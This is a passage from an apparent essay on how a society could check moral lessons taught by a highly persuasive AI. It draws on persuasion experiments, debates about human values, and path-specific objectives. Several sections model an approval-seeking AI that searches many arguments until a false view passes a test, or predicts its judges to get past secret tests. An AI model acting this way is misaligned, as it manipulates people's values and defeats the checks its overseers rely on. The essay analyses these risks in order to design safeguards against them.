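The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found no good evidence that any of the 275 people they measured individually was as persuasive as the AI.

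The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, the AI and canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

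That is far from being able to change anyone's mind about anything. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, so about half weren't persuaded even briefly. When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable when people got a new bonus after four and a half months. Changing what people say also differs from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and those that shifted attitudes most were not those that shifted behaviour most.

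The evidence about moral views is much thinner. Teng and colleagues point out that their chatbot's effect lasted at least two weeks, whereas earlier research found that people who adjust their views to match other people's usually revert within about three days. But comparing separate studies can't establish that AI's influence lasts longer, especially when the chatbot study was so small.

A governing AI also wouldn't have to rely on one conversation. Researchers know little about how repeated conversations with a persuasive AI affect people. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on 770 Italian adults who had such conversations in four waves, but a child in the wild-animal country would hear from the AI every school day.

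### Whether persuasiveness keeps growing

Larger models seem to be only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 people. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. At that rate, another 40 points would take about 25 tenfold increases.

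Developers can increase a model's persuasiveness more by changing how they train it after its initial training on text than by making it larger. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Among models that different companies had post-trained using their own methods, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

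Other comparisons have mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between three families of models, but it included only three to five studies of each. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched. Persuasiveness may therefore still be rising. Some theories of communication hold that people can be persuaded only so far, so it may also level off, but nobody has shown where the limit is.

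The tests could fail long before an AI can persuade people of everything. The AI needs only one argument that gets a mistaken view past a test, and it may have time to look for one.

### Searching for an argument that passes

Suppose true views always pass the country's test, and one in a thousand of the arguments an AI could give for a false view would pass too. An AI that offers one argument at random gets the false view through 0.1% of the time. If it tries *n* independent arguments and keeps any that passes, its chance of success is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

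| Arguments tried | Chance that the false view passes | Discriminating power | Probability of progress after a pass, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 100 | 99% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1.0 | 50% |

The test and the people applying it are the same in every row. A pass is nearly conclusive if the AI offered the first argument it found, but worthless if it searched through ten thousand.

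A stricter test only slows down the search for an argument that passes. If one argument in a million would pass, an AI that tries ten thousand has about a 1% chance of finding one, but an AI that tries three million has about a 95% chance. At one argument per second, three million would take about five weeks, or much less if many copies of the AI worked at once.

This is close to the worst case, because real arguments aren't independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one bad argument may all fail for the same reason. Some false views may also have no argument that would pass. For example, an AI could search forever without finding an argument that makes a working calculator report that 8,633 is prime, but the country has no equally reliable way to check answers to questions about wolves.

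An AI can mislead people without intending to. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of 12 or 20 candidates at every turn. This made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive, but it also reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for less accurate replies. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't detectably more persuasive.

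The same method added only about 0.6 points to models that companies had already trained thoroughly, perhaps because the 20 candidate replies were too alike for selecting among them to achieve much. An AI that could vary the films, the examples and the order of the syllabus, and learn from thirty years of results, would have far more to choose from.

People can also do the selecting. Suppose ten thousand honest teachers each write a lesson in favour of redesigning ecosystems, and the education ministry keeps the one that does best against the critics. Every teacher believes what they wrote, but the ministry has run the same search as an approval-seeking AI. An honest AI becomes just as hard to test if its developers train many versions and release whichever one passes the test.

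### Arguments far from ordinary experience

Dai gives a reason to expect that convincing arguments for moral mistakes exist and that an AI could find them. He compares people's values with machine-learned classifiers. An image classifier may label ordinary photographs correctly but call a bus an ostrich after someone alters the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Dai used to think that people probably had something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The comparison persuaded him that people probably judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of situations.

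One of Dai's examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Is it wrong to shut the game down? Does it help to save it first, if you never plan to restart it? Does it matter if identical creatures are living in another copy? Dai sees no reason to trust people's instincts here, because those instincts developed in a world without such creatures. When a commenter asked how people's values could be wrong about themselves, he admitted he had no formal account, and only thought it odd to treat someone's almost random reactions to strange cases as their real values.

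Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it looked. He expected people's quick reactions to go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations, but people can also reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike our ancestors', whereas classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from.

Dai accepted that people might eventually reason their way to the right answers if they had enough time and friendly company. But he thought they could be wrong for a long time first, and that perhaps only a few would get there. He also agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two conflict. This check protects people from each other much of the time, but he doubted it would work against something searching harder for their weaknesses. He cited cults and Nazism as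 cases where even human persuaders had overcome it. Shah agreed, on balance, that there were probably arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate, already accepted that people behave badly in some situations and that manipulating values is much easier than deliberating well. He asked what the comparison with classifiers added, since the remedies for people are quite different. He suggested learning more about what corrupts people's values, building AIs that are better at helping people work out what they want, and changing institutions. Dai replied that the comparison should make us trust people's judgement much less. Christiano said they still disagreed mildly about how important and tractable this problem is compared with others.

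The argument doesn't show how common such persuasive mistakes are, and the table above depends on that number. But it does suggest that an approval-seeking AI would find them in unfamiliar cases. Citizens have had practice judging claims about farms and hunting, but much less judging whether a month as a simulated fawn counts as evidence. The country might treat unfamiliar cases with more suspicion and wait whenever people's instincts and reasoning disagree. The AI would then have to search longer, because a lesson would need to satisfy both. If one lesson in a thousand satisfies people's reasoning and, independently, one in a thousand satisfies their instincts, one in a million satisfies both.

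### The tests compared by teacher

How well a test works against such a teacher depends on who gives the verdict and who supplies the evidence. In the table, a test "works" if it would catch a good deal of drift even if the AI were far more persuasive than any person.

| Test | Who gives the verdict | Who supplies the evidence | If the AI is honestly mistaken | If the AI seeks approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
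| Change through reasons | Inspectors | The AI, through its lessons | Fails | Fails once it learns what they look for |
| Approval by people it taught | Its pupils | The AI | Fails | Fails |
| Approval by people it hasn't taught | Outsiders | Human intermediaries | Partly works | Fails if it can predict the outsiders |
| Surviving counter-argument | Citizens | Holdouts or a rival AI | Partly works, if its replies are limited | Fails |
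| Convergence | Many communities | The AI, their shared teacher | Fails | Fails |
| Correcting errors of fact | Independent measurers | Forests and animals | Works | Works |
| Correcting errors of value | Readers of the story | The AI | Fails | Fails |
| Trustworthy teacher | Examiners, before the schools open | The AI's behaviour and internal workings | Fails | May work, if they can read its motives |

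Most of the tests' failures occur where the AI supplies the evidence, taught the judges, or both. An ordinary persuader may find it somewhat easier to convince people of true claims than false ones, but that gives people little protection from a persuader that can keep searching for false claims they will believe.

Honesty doesn't make an AI less persuasive, so the test of counter-argument needs limits even when the teacher is sincere. If a retired forester makes one good objection and the AI answers with 37 factual claims, roughly the number per conversation in the 2026 experiments, citizens may side with the AI whether or not it is right. A rival AI could reply just as fast, but if both AIs can find a convincing argument for either conclusion, the citizens' verdict depends on which one searched harder.

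The result of a measurement doesn't depend on whether anyone finds it convincing. If an ecologist finds more starving deer in the redesigned valley than before, she has caught a mistake, however well the AI describes the valley. This only works if the AI neither chose what to count nor kept the records.

Examining the AI's motives is the only test that is more useful against an approval-seeking AI than against a mistaken one. If researchers can read those motives from its internal workings, they don't need to judge the lessons. They should avoid long conversations with it while they decide. Most of the conditions Bentham's Bulldog lists for handing over decisions depend at least partly on how the AI behaves, and a very persuasive AI could satisfy those by behaving well.

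Each test that survives also makes the country miss some true lessons. If outsiders would reject 80% of improvements, as we supposed earlier, a country that let them veto changes would learn only one true lesson in five. A country that accepted only what measurements supported could learn that most voles die young, but not whether that matters. If redesign is right for reasons that depend on values, the country would never learn that. Examining motives has smaller drawbacks, mainly some delay and the occasional sound AI that fails, but it doesn't correct a sincere teacher's mistakes.

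Outsiders and motive examiners work better together because each is useful against the teacher that defeats the other. Suppose half of all candidate AIs seek approval, and half of the value changes taught by either kind of AI are drift. These outsiders, who are more generous than the earlier ones, pass progress 90% of the time with either teacher. They pass drift 10% of the time with an honest AI and always with an approval-seeking one. A pass then raises the probability of progress from 0.5 to 0.62. If an examination first removes 90% of approval-seeking AIs and 10% of honest ones, a pass raises it to 0.83.

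### Keeping the test out of the teacher's reach

An approval-seeking AI can't search for arguments that pass the test unless it can find out which ones do. The simplest protection is to write the test before the schools open, keep it secret, and limit how often the AI may take it. If one in a thousand arguments for a false view would pass and the AI may submit one a year, a false view has about a 3% chance of passing within thirty years. A pass would still raise the probability of progress from 50% to about 97%.

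That protection is much weaker if the AI can predict the verdict. Suppose its model of the judges predicts a pass for every argument that would pass, but also for 1% of those that would fail. If the AI submits only arguments that the model predicts will pass, the false view's chance of passing rises from 0.1% to about 9% per attempt. Over thirty such attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%.

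The AI could build its model from its own records. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations, far fewer than a national school system would hold. So besides keeping the test secret, the country should stop the AI from learning which of its past lessons changed people's minds. That would make the AI worse at ordinary teaching, just as a mathematics teacher would be worse at it without seeing the pupils' answers.

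Secrecy doesn't protect against an honest mistake that the AI shares with the people who wrote the test. If they wrote in the first year that only suffering matters, an AI that made the same mistake would pass without searching for anything.

The country could also limit what the AI says. This has some experimental support, because holding the AI to human length and speed removed its advantage over coached debaters. But those debaters still moved people by nearly ten points, and an AI teaches millions of children at once. People who talked to the slower AI also gave ratings about 12 points lower, out of 100, for how much they had learned and how strong its arguments were.

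Limiting what the AI teaches might help more. The country could let the AI explain how ecosystems work and leave it to human teachers to say what people owe to wolves. The AI would still decide which facts to mention, so someone would have to check its selection. Human teachers would also make moral mistakes, but there would be many of them, so they would be less likely to all make the same one.

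### Removing the incentive to change people

The protections so far are meant to stop an AI from persuading people when it would gain by doing so. Developers could instead train the AI so that it gains nothing from persuading them.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's preferences are one of its main examples. The paper's method lets an AI pursue its goal but gives it no credit for benefits from changing the delicate part.

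Let *a* be an action the AI could take and *ā* a default action. Let *Z*(*a*) be the values people would have after *a*, and let *U* measure how well the AI meets its goal. An ordinary AI chooses *a* to maximise the expected value of

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)).

An AI trained by their method maximises the expected value of

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)).

It scores each action as though people's values had developed the way they would have under the default.

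In one of their examples, an AI wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. The new kind of AI treats the person's position as delicate and calculates its rewards as if the person will stay put. Pushing gains it nothing, so it goes the long way round for a reward of 1. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. So it responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no reason to cause them.

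In the wild-animal country, an AI rewarded for parents' approval would gain by making parents easier to please. With the new objective, it would score each lesson by what parents would think if their values had developed without its influence, so it would no longer gain by changing those values.

But it might still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it.

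They think people's political preferences might be stable because people already hear from many sides trying to influence them. A child with one teacher has much less of this protection. The method also needs a default, which again raises the problem of defining what doing nothing would mean for an AI that already runs the schools.

An AI that is honestly mistaken about morality may have no incentive to change anyone's values and still pass on its mistake when it answers an ordinary question, such as why a fox ate a duckling. Removing the incentive to change people's values also removes the incentive to improve them. That design would suit an AI that only ran a water supply, but a country that wanted moral instruction from its AI would have to restore the incentive.

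### Slower lessons and decisions that people can undo

Slower teaching would give people more time to think of objections, which matters if Dai is right that explicit reasoning may take a long time to find the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have given people less chance to question its claims than human persuaders' messages did.

The country could also stop the AI's lessons on a subject for a year before anyone votes on it. The 2026 follow-up suggests that most of the effect of a single conversation would fade by then. But it doesn't show that people hold on to true conclusions longer than false ones, so the break might erase as much learning as drift. People who grew up with the lessons may hardly change their minds in a year. An approval-seeking AI that knew about the break would also look for lessons whose effects outlast it.

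Reversible decisions limit the harm a mistake does, though they don't help people recognise the mistake. The country could redesign one valley and leave the wolves in the others, or use contraceptives that wear off instead of altering the animals' genes. If people later decided they had been wrong, they could let the valley go back to what it was. But if redesign is right, this caution harms the animals in the other valleys, which go on starving.

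Being able to reverse a decision is little use if nobody will ever want to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people might one day use neuroscience or brain implants to make their own and their children's beliefs much harder to change. A country that wanted to keep its decisions reversible would have to forbid this, even for parents who sincerely believed they were protecting their children from error. It could also end each redesign programme after ten years unless the ecologists' counts met a target set before the programme began.

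### Refusing to listen

People who know that an AI can argue convincingly for anything can defend themselves by ignoring its arguments. This is reasonable if the AI has no truth advantage, but it means they will also ignore the AI when it has found a real moral mistake.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of a serious danger that people may become more stubborn and suspicious of arguments in general, and that events may move too fast for them to sort good advice from bad. It says the biggest risk from radical new ideas may be that society doesn't take them seriously enough. There isn't much sign of this suspicion yet. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. People may become warier after a few scandals.

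The same paper says AI's effect on people's reasoning will probably be good overall. It suggests that AIs could point out subtle manipulation, including by other AIs, and earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts. Citizens might then ignore fewer good arguments about facts. The paper also raises the hope that this trust might extend to questions that are harder to check. As with the AI's record at the water company, that trust could be misplaced when the questions are moral.

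A country could refuse only some of the AI's teaching, for instance by listening to it about anything measurable and ignoring it on everything else. The country would then avoid the AI's mistakes about values but keep its own mistakes. Slaveholders who followed such a policy in 1800 could have learned from an AI that the people they enslaved were not content, but not that owning them was wrong.

Refusal also protects some people better than others. Dai points out that people who are sure they need no further moral development can tell their own AI to block any message that might change their values. People who think they may be wrong can't do that without also blocking the correction they hope for. If persuasive AIs compete for converts over several generations, the communities that change least may be those that were most certain at the start, regardless of what they believed.
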